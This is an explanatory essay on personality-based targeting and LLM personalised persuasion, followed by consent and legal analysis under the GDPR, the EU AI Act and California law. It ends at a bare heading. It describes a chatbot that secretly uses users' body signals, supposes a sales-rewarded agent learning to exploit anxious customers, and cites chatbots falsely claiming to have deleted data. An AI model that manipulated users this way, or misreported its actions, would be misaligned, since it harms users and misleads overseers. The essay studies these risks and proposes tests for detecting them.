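Psychological targeting means trying to influence people with messages chosen or worded to suit their psychological traits. Much of the public fear of it goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In 2018 newspapers reported that it had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most without their consent, to profile voters. Although the misuse of data is well established, it has not been established that this changed anyone's vote. Matz and colleagues mention media reports that a 2016 campaign used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, but say it is uncertain whether the reports are true.

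After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the Stanford Graduate School of Business asked whether psychological targeting works. Michal Kosinski, one of Matz's co-authors, who never worked for the company, said it does. The evidence was three advertising campaigns that together reached more than 3.7 million people.

Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes, the pages and topics users had marked as liked, but not by personality. Matz and colleagues used the MyPersonality data, which linked users' Likes to their personality questionnaire scores. For each trait, they picked the Likes whose fans had the highest and lowest average scores. Someone who liked "Stargate" counted as an introvert, and someone who liked "Making People Laugh" as an extravert.

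The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to extraverted and introverted women for a week. Each group saw some advertisements designed for extraverts and others designed for introverts. The second advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness. The third advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were introverted on average. It compared the game's usual slogan, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with one written for introverts, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

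The paper's abstract reports up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. The table converts the results to absolute numbers.

| Product | Outcome | Matched advertisement | Other advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Clicks per 1,000 people reached | 3.3 | 3.3 (mismatched) |
| Beauty products | Purchases per 100,000 people reached | 15.1 | 9.8 (mismatched) |
| Crossword app | Clicks per 1,000 people reached | 15.2 | 11.1 (mismatched) |
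| Crossword app | Installations per 1,000 people reached | 6.6 | 5.1 (mismatched) |
| Puzzle game | Clicks per 1,000 people reached | 7.3 | 5.6 (usual slogan) |
| Puzzle game | Installations per 1,000 people reached | 3.7 | 3.2 (usual slogan) |

The 50% increase in purchases means that the retailer made one more sale for every 19,000 or so women who saw a matched advertisement instead of a mismatched one, so hardly anybody's behaviour changed. But the retailer spent about £1,900 on each kind, and the matched advertisements brought in 238 purchases, compared with 152 for the mismatched ones. A difference that is negligible for one customer can therefore be valuable to a company.

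The beauty and crossword campaigns had no neutral advertisement, so their results could mean that matching attracts people, that mismatching puts them off, or both. The puzzle game campaign compared a tailored slogan with an ordinary one, and the tailored slogan brought one extra installation for every 2,000 people. It might have worked better on everyone, whatever their personality, although Matz and colleagues present further evidence that this was not the whole explanation.

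### Who saw which advertisement

The most serious objection is that nobody assigned people to advertisements at random. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery software determined who in each audience saw which advertisement, and such software is designed to reach people who are likely to respond. Introverts who saw the introverted advertisement may therefore have differed from introverts who saw the extraverted one. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people low in openness saw the matched advertisement and 8,926 saw the mismatched one, whereas a coin toss for each person would have produced two nearly equal groups.

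In the beauty campaign, matched and mismatched advertisements drew clicks at the same rate, but there were 4.6 purchases per 100 clicks on the matched ones and 3.0 on the mismatched ones. Perhaps a matched advertisement put women in a better mood to buy, or perhaps Facebook showed it to women who were more likely to buy anyway.

Matz and colleagues answer part of the objection by showing that the effects remained when they controlled for age and, in the crossword campaign, for gender too. But delivery software can use far more information than that. It also would not have needed to find keener buyers for the matched advertisement in every audience, because matching made a clear difference only in some. Introverts bought nearly twice as often after a matched advertisement (15.9 purchases per 100,000 compared with 8.1), while the difference among extraverts (14.4 compared with 11.4) is small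 enough to be chance. In the crossword campaign, matching made a clear difference to installations only among people low in openness.

Other critics, Sharp and colleagues, argued that the findings refute psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected this in *Reply to Sharp et al* and called the effects robust. The campaigns are good evidence that an advertiser can profit from personality targeting, but weaker evidence that the profit came from matching the message to personality.

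### Messages written by an LLM

In 2017 people had to write every version of an advertisement, but an LLM can write one for each trait in seconds. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had people rate AI-generated iPhone advertisements aimed at different traits and state how much they would pay for the phone. More extraverted people rated the extraverted message as more effective and were willing to pay about $33 more for each standard deviation of extraversion. The corresponding figure for openness was $19, but this could have been due to chance.

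Those figures depend on people's measured traits. Suppose the phone maker sends the extraverted message to customers whose inferred extraversion is one standard deviation above average. If inferred and self-reported scores have a linear relation with correlation r, these customers' self-reported extraversion will average only r standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is r × $33. That is about $4 for Peters and colleagues' plain assistant (r = .12) and about $15 for their chatbot that secretly rated users (r = .44). These amounts are also based on what people said they would pay for a phone, which may be more than they would actually pay.

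Simchon and colleagues (2024) studied the tailoring of political messages to individuals or very small groups in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. According to Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*, ChatGPT rewrote neutral public health messages for people high or low in openness. In four British samples, one of 440 people and three of about 800, participants each rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements on a five-point scale. They found messages that suited their personality more persuasive.

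But people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which such ratings correlated at .41 with attitudes or intentions. That relation is real, but it accounts for only about 17% of the differences between people in those attitudes or intentions.

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), a follow-up study, is relevant to both definitions of manipulation. Participants still found advertisements that matched their openness more persuasive after a warning, which suggests that the advantage did not depend on concealment. People may like messages that suit them, just as they prefer some writing styles to others. A company may cite its notice to customers as proof that it does not manipulate them, but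 the notice does not show that they can resist the targeting.

### Comparison with a good generic message

For an operator, the relevant alternative to a tailored message is the best single message it could send to everyone. Studies that make this comparison find much smaller gains from tailoring.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a web application that gave GPT-4 people's own reports of their demographics and politics. In an example from the University of Oxford (2024), a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a degree and a 61-year-old religious conservative man who finished only high school would get very different messages. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, report that this study and a 2025 one by Hackenburg and a larger team found that tailoring added little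 value over strong generic prompts. An earlier experiment by Argyle and colleagues with GPT-3 also found only modest gains, according to Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) in *LLM-Generated Ads*.

This suggests why tailoring may add little: a capable LLM already picks arguments that work on most people. It does not refute Simchon and colleagues, because tailoring to age and politics differs from tailoring to personality, and rating an advertisement differs from reporting an attitude to a policy.

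Meguellati and colleagues report that in a well-known debating experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in roughly two-thirds of trials when it had demographic information about the person it was debating. This result is not evidence that personality profiles make an agent more persuasive. Operators often already hold demographic details, so a company can give up trait scores and keep this kind of influence.

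Meguellati and colleagues tested personality targeting directly, with 400 people. GPT-3.5 and human writers each wrote one-line advertisements for an invented phone, the Xphone, aimed at people high in openness or high in neuroticism. After seeing GPT-3.5's openness advertisement, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.69 for everyone else who saw it. Its neuroticism advertisement scored lower among people high in neuroticism (3.77) than among the rest (4.15), though this difference was not significant. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people become more cautious when an advertisement touches on their worries.

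The openness result comes from comparing different people's ratings of the same advertisement, so people high in openness may have liked the idea of a new phone, whatever the wording. A fairer test would show them both an openness advertisement and a neutral one.

A second experiment, with 800 people, used no profiles. Participants chose between AI-generated and human-made Xphone advertisements that appealed to authority, popularity, reason or scarcity. They chose the AI-generated ones 59.1% of the time overall and 63% of the time for appeals to authority, where the preference was strongest. This shows that an agent without a profile can still persuade people, by legitimate means or otherwise. The experiment didn't compare general appeals with personal ones, so it doesn't show that general appeals work better.

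Donations are a stricter test than ratings. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave people a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity's appeal was generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone quite different. GPT-4.5 wrote half the appeals and humans wrote the other half.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones, and falsely tailored appeals raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, tailored appeals received an average of 13.7% of a ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones. This is a relative gain of 23%, but only about a quarter of a cent. The appeals were also tailored to demographics rather than personality, and most people probably think less carefully about ten cents than about buying a new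 phone.

### How an inaccurate profile limits manipulation

The falsely tailored appeals point to a cost of targeting with an unreliable profile. Suppose the phone maker has two sales messages for its repair plan, one for customers above the median on neuroticism and one for customers below it. Suppose also that a mismatched message loses as many sales, compared with a neutral one, as a matched message gains. If a share p of customers get the right message, the company keeps this much of the effect that a perfect profile would have:

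p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Under the bell-curve assumption behind the earlier accuracy formula, p is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so the share of the effect that remains is:

2·arcsin(r)/π

Suppose that 10 in 100 customers buy the plan after a neutral message, 12 after a matched one and 8 after a mismatched one.

| Correlation of the profile with self-report | Share of the full effect | Extra sales per million customers |
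|---|---|---|
| .12 (plain assistant) | 8% | 1,500 |
| .44 (chatbot that secretly rates users) | 29% | 5,800 |
| .56 (ratings by someone who knows the person well) | 38% | 7,600 |
| 1 (perfect profile) | 100% | 20,000 |

These reductions apply to effects measured with questionnaire scores, but not to the Facebook campaigns, because the advertisers were already using inferred traits, which contained errors.

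If a mismatch does more damage than a match does good, the company may even lose sales. It gains only if p, the probability of a match, is greater than ℓ/(g + ℓ), where g is the gain from a match and ℓ the loss from a mismatch. When the loss is twice the gain, p has to exceed 67%, and even the chatbot that secretly rates users reaches only 65%. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, people rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's generic appeals at 4.94 out of 7, its tailored appeals at 4.93 and its falsely tailored appeals at 4.55. Correct tailoring brought no gain on these ratings, so no profile would be accurate enough to make tailoring worthwhile. However, the false profiles were an extreme case, because they reversed the reader's gender, politics and religiosity all at once.

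The profile is most reliable for the people whom a frightening message can hurt most, so its errors protect them less than other customers. A company can target only the 10% of people with the highest inferred neuroticism. At r = .44, it would judge 80% of them correctly, and a frightening message to this group would keep 60% of its full effect.

### An agent that monitored people's bodies

A personality profile changes slowly, but people's reactions change during a conversation. Wei and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot is secretly given information about those reactions. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, and in each one GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion the participant had stated.

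In two of the four conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size varied during each turn, along with their resting averages. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two conversations, it received neither the measurements nor these instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through, after one conversation of each kind.

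While the sensing was secret, it raised the chatbot's perceived persuasiveness from 2.33 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale. That is a difference of 1.42 points, but with so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 2.17. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). They moved away from the chatbot's position in six conversations in each condition.

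These are large effects, but the body signals may not have caused them. The researchers switched the data and the instructions on and off together, so the instruction to choose a suitable tone could have produced the effects. The chatbot also asked questions less often when sensing was on. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when sensing was off, and people may find a chatbot more convincing when it makes statements than when it keeps asking questions. A third version, with the same instructions but another person's heart rate and pupil data, would show whether the user's own signals made a difference.

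The effect of telling people is just as unclear. After the disclosure, the advantage in perceived persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance. But the disclosure always came before the third conversation, so tiredness or boredom could also explain the change. Although the ratings fell, how far people moved towards the chatbot's position did not clearly change. One participant knew about the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". People who know about the sensing may thus be no better at noticing when it affects an argument.

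The experiment concerns momentary states rather than traits, which makes the risk broader for the phone maker. If a customer writes "I'm worried", an agent can exploit that worry immediately, without a headset or a neuroticism score, so deleting every trait score would not prevent this kind of manipulation.

### What scale and repetition could change

The published effects are mostly small and come from single advertisements or short sessions. An agent that people use every day could influence them more strongly.

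One is cost. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. Only one of their 12 comparisons involved personalisation, so the result is little evidence about profiles. But if an LLM persuades as well as a human, a company can have a salesperson's influence in every chat for very little money. The table of extra sales shows that even a weak profile can then be profitable, because it could bring 1,500 extra sales per million customers, although the effect is too small to notice in any single conversation.

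Access to people matters too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that fears about AI in the 2024 elections were overblown, partly because microtargeting had limited effects and campaigns struggled to reach the people they wanted. A support agent doesn't have that difficulty, because the customer came to it needing help and will probably read every line.

Small differences in persuasiveness can also add up when an agent repeats an offer. Suppose the agent offers a repair plan once a month. An honest offer persuades 2% of the customers who haven't yet bought the plan each time, and one that plays on their fears persuades 2.3%. After one month the difference is 0.3 percentage points. After two years, 38.4% of customers have bought the plan with the honest offer and 42.8% with the fear-based one, a difference of 4.4 points. This assumes that both offers stay equally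 effective each month. Their effect might fade, because people who recognise an attempt to persuade them often begin to resist or reinterpret it, a reaction that psychologists describe in the Persuasion Knowledge Model.

Caffier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which one personalised conversation with an LLM reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted two months. The LLM answered the evidence each person had given for their belief, so it persuaded them through their own judgement. This required information about what they thought but not about their personality traits.

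Most worryingly, an agent could learn manipulation from its own results. If the phone maker rewards the agent for sales, and anxious customers buy more after a frightening reply, training will make such replies more common. No employee would have decided to exploit anxious people, and an auditor would find no rule to that effect. None of the experiments above followed people through months of conversation with such an agent.

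An operator that measures users' trust could also have a business reason to hide personalised advertising. Meguellati and colleagues describe a study by Tang and colleagues in which people often failed to notice personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. When the chatbot disclosed the advertisements, people trusted it less and found it more intrusive.

### A test for the operator's own agent

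The phone maker can test for exploitation by comparing sales of the repair plan to customers who need it and customers who don't. A message that persuades people through their own judgement should sell far more plans to those who need one. Suppose 100 anxious customers have an ageing battery and no warranty, while another 100 have a warranty that already covers everything in the plan. The company randomly gives half of each group a clear explanation and the other half a reply the agent writes with access to the profile. The table shows illustrative results.

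| Reply | Buyers among the 50 who need the plan | Buyers among the 50 who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 20 | 2 |
| Reply written with the profile | 25 | 15 |

The profile brings in 18 more sales, but 13 of them are to people who gain nothing from the plan. All 18 would count as successes in a sales report. The company should fully refund everyone in the test who didn't need the plan, and stop the test early if a pattern like this appears.

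The company can test for concealment at the same time by telling a random half of the customers who get the profile-based reply why they are seeing it, with a note such as "Your messages suggest that you worry about losing data." If sales drop sharply among those customers, the reply depended on their not knowing. If sales stay the same, the company has ruled out only that dependence, since the warning study found that people can know about targeting and still respond to it. It should judge the test by purchases and cancellations rather than customers' ratings of the reply. Wei and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after the disclosure, but those ratings did not reliably show whether their opinions had changed.

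Finally, the company needs to vary the profile separately from the instructions. If it adds a neuroticism score and an instruction to "address the customer's concerns" together, it will repeat the flaw in the headset experiment. A third group of customers should get replies written with the same instruction but another customer's score. If they buy as many unneeded plans as the customers whose own scores were used, the instruction is at fault, and deleting the profile will not fix the problem.

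## Obtaining consent and meeting the law

Profiling people without their consent can wrong them even if the profile never leads the agent to manipulate them. People can consent only if they know what an LLM can infer about them and are free to refuse.

### What people think an LLM can infer

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people can guess what an LLM will infer from a text. In June and July 2025, 240 US adults each read four short, AI-written comments in the style of an online forum. Each comment allowed an LLM to infer one of eight facts about the writer, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely an LLM was to infer each of the eight.

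Participants recognised the right fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. Only 8% recognised all four facts, and 14% recognised none. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

Someone who believed that LLMs can infer everything would have scored 100% on this measure, so the researchers also gave credit for ruling out the other seven facts. Participants averaged .58 on the combined measure, compared with .40 for random answers and .50 for answering "very likely" to everything. People therefore have some idea of what an LLM can infer, but not much.

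Participants also struggled to prevent an inference they knew about. Their rewrites of the comments succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT given a simple instruction. In one comment, the writer mentioned driving people around, which suggested a taxi driver. One participant changed this to giving people rides, which left the clue in place.

The participants knew that they were looking for hidden facts, so a customer asking about a broken phone would probably notice less. None of the eight facts was a personality trait, and traits are probably harder to anticipate. It is easy to see why someone who mentions driving people around might be a taxi driver, but few people know that frequent use of the word "I" is weakly linked to neuroticism. An operator therefore can't treat a customer's decision to keep typing as consent to a personality score.

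### When people accept inferences

Many people who see what has been inferred about them mind less than critics expect. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what an LLM could infer from their own chat histories. The inferences fell into six categories, including psychological traits. Each participant picked one inference per category, and the software added the most sensitive of the rest. Participants rated 215 inferences in total on scales from 1 to 5.

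Participants' average comfort rating was 4.0, and they reported more interest than distress. But 14 of the 18 rated at least one inference 1 or 2. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising.

| Participants' view of the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
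| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

A clear notice could reduce the surprise, but it might not raise comfort by the 1.4 points that separate the last two rows, because the surprising inferences may also have been worse in other ways.

One participant was upset by an inference about her perseverance under strain, which she hadn't expected the LLM to draw from her own messages about caregiving and coursework. Another agreed with an inference about her planning habits but couldn't see why ChatGPT would need it. Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate but considered 23 of those not worth the system knowing, so accuracy alone doesn't make an inference acceptable.

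Comfort also varied with who would use the inference and why. Average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used the inference to improve future conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to target advertisements, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act for the user. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so it is unclear which mattered more. One participant was less bothered by visible recommendations than by a system "changing how it talks to you", as agents that adapt to personality do.

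The phone maker's customers would probably give lower ratings than these. People who dislike profiling are unlikely to volunteer for a study that analyses their chat histories, and the participants were unusually familiar with AI. They had also chosen to use ChatGPT, whereas a customer with a broken phone has to use whatever support the phone maker offers.

### Agreeing without wanting to

In *The Benefits and Caveats of Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents in Mental Health Care*, a qualitative study, Ahmad, Siemon and colleagues (2021) found that agents that adapt to their users' personalities could support people's mental health, but that participants worried about trust and privacy.

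The same group later interviewed six mental health professionals. All six considered the ability to capture a patient's personality the most valuable feature such an agent could have, and all considered openness about patients' data essential. None of them had used the agent, but their answers show that people can want both personality adaptation and disclosure.

People may also agree to share a profile they would rather keep private. In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015), Jeffrey Warshaw and colleagues studied how people react to profiles of their personality and values. According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, the 18 volunteers came from one business in the San Francisco Bay Area, and an iPad app created the profiles from their Facebook posts or tweets.

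Participants found their profiles "creepily accurate" and disliked sharing them in many situations, but they shared them anyway because they feared the social risks of refusing. If every other job applicant attaches a profile, for example, an employer may wonder what the one who refuses is hiding. The researchers also saw signs of learned helplessness, in which people stop resisting because they expect resistance to make no difference.

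Participants trusted the "expert" algorithm so much that they felt unqualified to make significant changes to their own profiles, whether or not those profiles were right. An operator therefore can't assume that customers agree with a profile because they left it unedited, or that they wanted it because they clicked "Accept".

### What valid consent requires

Consent to personality inference is valid only if it meets five conditions. Suppose the phone maker's chat window shows this notice: "We use your conversations to personalise your experience. By continuing to chat, you agree."

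| Condition | How the general notice does |
|---|---|
| The customer knows that the company infers personality traits | It fails, because "personalise" could mean remembering which phone the customer owns |
| The customer knows the purpose | It fails, because "your experience" could include repair advice, sales offers or both |
| The customer knows who will receive the traits | It fails, because it names nobody |
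| Refusing costs the customer nothing | It fails, because the only way to refuse is to give up the chat |
| The customer can withdraw consent later | It fails, because it mentions no way to do so |

Customers can refuse without penalty only if those who say no get the same answers, at the same speed and price, and the company doesn't ask them again in every chat. Someone with a dying battery will find it hard to weigh a request to infer their personality, so the company should ask after the repair, about future chats.

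When a user withdraws consent, the system has to stop inferring their personality and delete their scores. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends testing whether a chatbot has deleted information or is only temporarily suppressing it, and warns that chatbots may wrongly tell users that they have carried out a request. The phone maker should therefore make withdrawal trigger a deletion in its database, so that deletion doesn't depend on an LLM's reply.

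This notice meets all five conditions:

> May we estimate your personality from future chats? A computer would score how careful you are and how easily you worry. We would use the scores only to decide how much detail and reassurance to include in repair advice. Only our support team and ExampleAI, which runs the chatbot for us, could see them. We would delete them after 30 days.
>
> If you say no, you will get the same help at the same speed. If you say yes, you can change your mind in Chat settings, and we will delete the scores at once.
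>
> Yes / No

The two buttons should look alike, and the company should treat a customer who ignores the notice as having refused. The notice is valid only if it is true. If a session-replay tool also receives the scores, the company has misstated the recipients, and if backups keep the scores for 180 days, it can't promise to delete them at once. Customers whose memory or judgement is failing need the additional checks described for companions.

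The notice has 95 words and takes about 25 seconds to read. Asking "Would you like a quick answer or every step?" takes about two seconds and gets the user's preference directly. Asking properly for consent therefore uses up much of the time that inference was supposed to save.

### Whether disclosure would spoil the conversation

Some designers object that a notice would make people self-conscious and the scores less accurate. People might write less freely, or try to appear more careful and calm than they are, as they do on questionnaires.

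Some evidence suggests that personality inference can work when it is disclosed. Matšenas and colleagues told participants what their study was for and reached an average correlation of .46 with self-report. Peters and colleagues' chatbot, which rated users secretly, reached .44. Secrecy therefore isn't necessary for this level of accuracy, but the comparison cannot show whether disclosure reduces accuracy, because the studies differed in other ways, including the number of conversations.

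Openness about an agent's design does not necessarily make it seem mechanical, either. In a study by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues, 60 people used sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality and came to see it as more human-like. However, the study did not involve inferring the users' own personalities.

A notice also doesn't have to interrupt every conversation. One of the six mental health professionals thought an agent should explain confidentiality at the start of the first session but not necessarily in every later one. Another suggested regular reminders. The phone maker could show its notice once and keep a small link to it in the chat window.

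The company can measure the effect of the notice by showing it to a random half of its customers, scoring only those who agree, and comparing the two halves on message length, satisfaction and the share of faults fixed. If customers who see the notice write less because they dislike being scored, scoring them secretly would have been against their wishes.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, reliability or behaviour. A neuroticism score calculated from a customer's chats fits this definition. An agent that writes more gently to a worried customer without calculating a score is harder to classify. The GDPR still applies to the chat, but a regulator would have to decide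 whether the agent had "evaluated" the customer.

The company needs a legal basis for the profile. One is consent, which under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Another is that the company needs the data to perform a contract, but a contract to repair a phone doesn't require a trait score.

The phone maker would probably rely on a third basis, its own legitimate interests, because it doesn't require consent. The company would have to show that the profile is necessary and that customers' interests do not outweigh its own. Necessity is hard to show if asking the customer one question would reveal the same preference. Customers' expectations matter too. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that people cannot reasonably expect a social network to use their data for personalised advertising without their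 consent, even if the service is free. A customer who asks a phone maker about a battery has even less reason to expect it to infer their personality.

Whichever legal basis the company chooses, it must tell customers why it processes their data, who receives the data and how long they are kept. Covert profiling breaks this rule even if the profile would otherwise have been lawful.

Customers also have rights over the profile:

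- **Access.** They can ask for a copy of their data, and the company normally has a month to reply. The copy has to include the neuroticism score as well as the messages behind it. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data.
- **Correction.** They can have inaccurate data corrected. It is unclear what this means for an estimate, but a customer could at least add a statement that the score is wrong.
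- **Objection.** If the company relies on legitimate interests, customers can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If it uses the profile for direct marketing, it must stop in every case.
- **Automated decisions.** The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A change of tone has no such effect, but an automatic refusal of credit does.

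The rule on automated decisions can also apply to whoever supplies the score. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The ruling could also apply to a broker that sells conscientiousness scores to lenders.

People who face such a decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court held in 2025 that this means an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A company that asked an LLM for a score would have trouble giving that explanation, because it would have no formula to describe.

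The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that the EU's institutions were still negotiating the GDPR amendments. An operator should check whether they have become law before relying on the details above.

### When a trait score becomes health data

The GDPR gives extra protection to health data. A company usually needs explicit consent to process it and cannot rely on legitimate interests alone. Personality is not one of the specially protected categories, but health data includes data about mental health, and people with high neuroticism are more likely to have anxiety or depression.

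The Court of Justice has interpreted the list broadly. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner can reveal the official's sexual orientation, which is on the list. In 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. In the Meta case, it held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. None of these cases concerned a personality score.

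Whether a high neuroticism score counts as health data should depend on what the company does with it. The strictest reading would always count it, because a high score makes a mental illness more probable, but a date of birth also makes some illnesses more probable, and companies do not treat every date of birth as health data. A company that uses a score of 3.9 only to decide how much reassurance to put in a repair guide learns little about illness. If it uses that score to find customers who probably have an anxiety disorder, it is processing health data, even if it is wrong about most of them.

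Free-text notes can cross this line unintentionally. An LLM told to record what makes a customer nervous may write "seems to be having panic attacks". An operator that stores neuroticism scores or notes about distress should therefore obtain explicit consent, which covers the operator under either reading.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*. Formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Companies that break a ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three of the bans could apply to a personality profile.

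The ban on manipulation covers subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques. A technique is illegal only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Suppose the phone maker's bot frightens anxious customers into keeping a $10-a-month repair plan they don't need. Each loses $120 a year, which a regulator might not consider significant. A bot that used the same technique to sell large loans would be much more likely to break the law.

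The second ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but only if they are due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and only if the AI causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. High neuroticism is not on that list, though an anxiety disorder might count as a disability, and serious debt as an economic situation. The law could therefore protect one anxious customer but not another with the same neuroticism score.

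The third ban, on social scoring, mentions "inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics" and applies to companies as well as governments. It covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time and produce a score that leads to bad treatment, if that treatment is disproportionate or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. If the phone maker scored customers over two years of support chats and an insurer then refused to cover those scored as anxious, the contexts might well be unrelated. Choosing a longer checklist for a customer would not count as bad treatment.

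### Why the emotion rules may miss text

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about people's bodies or physical behaviour. Words typed into a chat are not biometric data. The law firm CMS reports in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* that, under the Commission's guidelines, the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools does not cover inferring emotions from written text. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators are likely to follow them.

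The emotion rules can apply to a voice assistant. Under the same guidelines, the ban prohibits a call centre from using voice recognition to track its employees' emotions. The ban does not protect customers. For them, the Act requires only that the company disclose the emotion recognition and, once the rules for high-risk systems apply, follow those too. A text chatbot might also fall under the emotion rules if it analysed the rhythm of someone's typing, because that is physical behaviour.

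A system that inferred only traits from a recording might also fall outside the definition. Neuroticism, for example, is a lasting tendency to feel emotions such as fear, rather than an emotion itself. A company could not rely on this distinction for long if its system first detected fear in the voice and then averaged the results into a trait score.

### Recent changes to the AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. Its most important change for personality inference delays the detailed rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include recruitment, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. A company that builds personality inference into a hiring chatbot therefore has more time to comply. The rules would not cover an insurer that used trait scores to price phone insurance, because phone insurance is not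 on the list.

Despite the delay, a chatbot must be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Reed Smith lists this duty among the rules that have applied since 2 August 2026. But a chatbot can comply by saying it is an AI, without disclosing that it scores personality.

The amendments also added bans, unrelated to personality profiles, on AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

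Another change lets companies, in exceptional cases, process specially protected data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias in any AI system, not only in high-risk ones. The phone maker could use such data to check whether its scores misjudge customers from some ethnic groups. It must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the protected data once it has corrected the bias.

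The amended EU AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged, with narrow exceptions such as the one for bias checks. A system that the Act does not ban may still be illegal under other laws, including the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For a text chatbot that infers personality, the GDPR is usually stricter than the Act.

### How California treats inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers most large companies that do business in the state. Its definition of personal information includes inferences a company uses to create a profile of someone's "preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes" and abilities. A Big Five score fits that description closely.

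In 2022 California's Attorney General confirmed that customers' right to know what personal information a company holds about them covers inferences the company makes itself, even from information that is not private. Customers who ask are therefore entitled to see a neuroticism score the company has inferred about them. The company may be able to keep its method secret, but it must disclose the score unless it shows that a legal exception applies.

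The law's main weakness is that it generally lets companies profile adults without asking first, leaving adults to object afterwards. A company must disclose the categories of information it collects and its purposes. Customers can then tell it not to sell their data or share it for targeted advertising. California's regulations also require a company to get consent before using data in ways customers wouldn't reasonably expect. The phone maker could more easily argue that customers expect a chatbot to adjust its tone than that they expect a hidden score that helps the company sell repair plans.

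Deletion is another weak point. The law lets customers delete information that a company collected *from* them, but the company produces a trait score itself, so it might delete the chat and argue that it can keep the score. Customers can also ask the company to correct inaccurate information, though they would have to dispute an estimate of their own personality.

From 1 January 2027, further regulations will give Californians rights over automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not about customer service or phone insurance.

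### One covert bot under three laws

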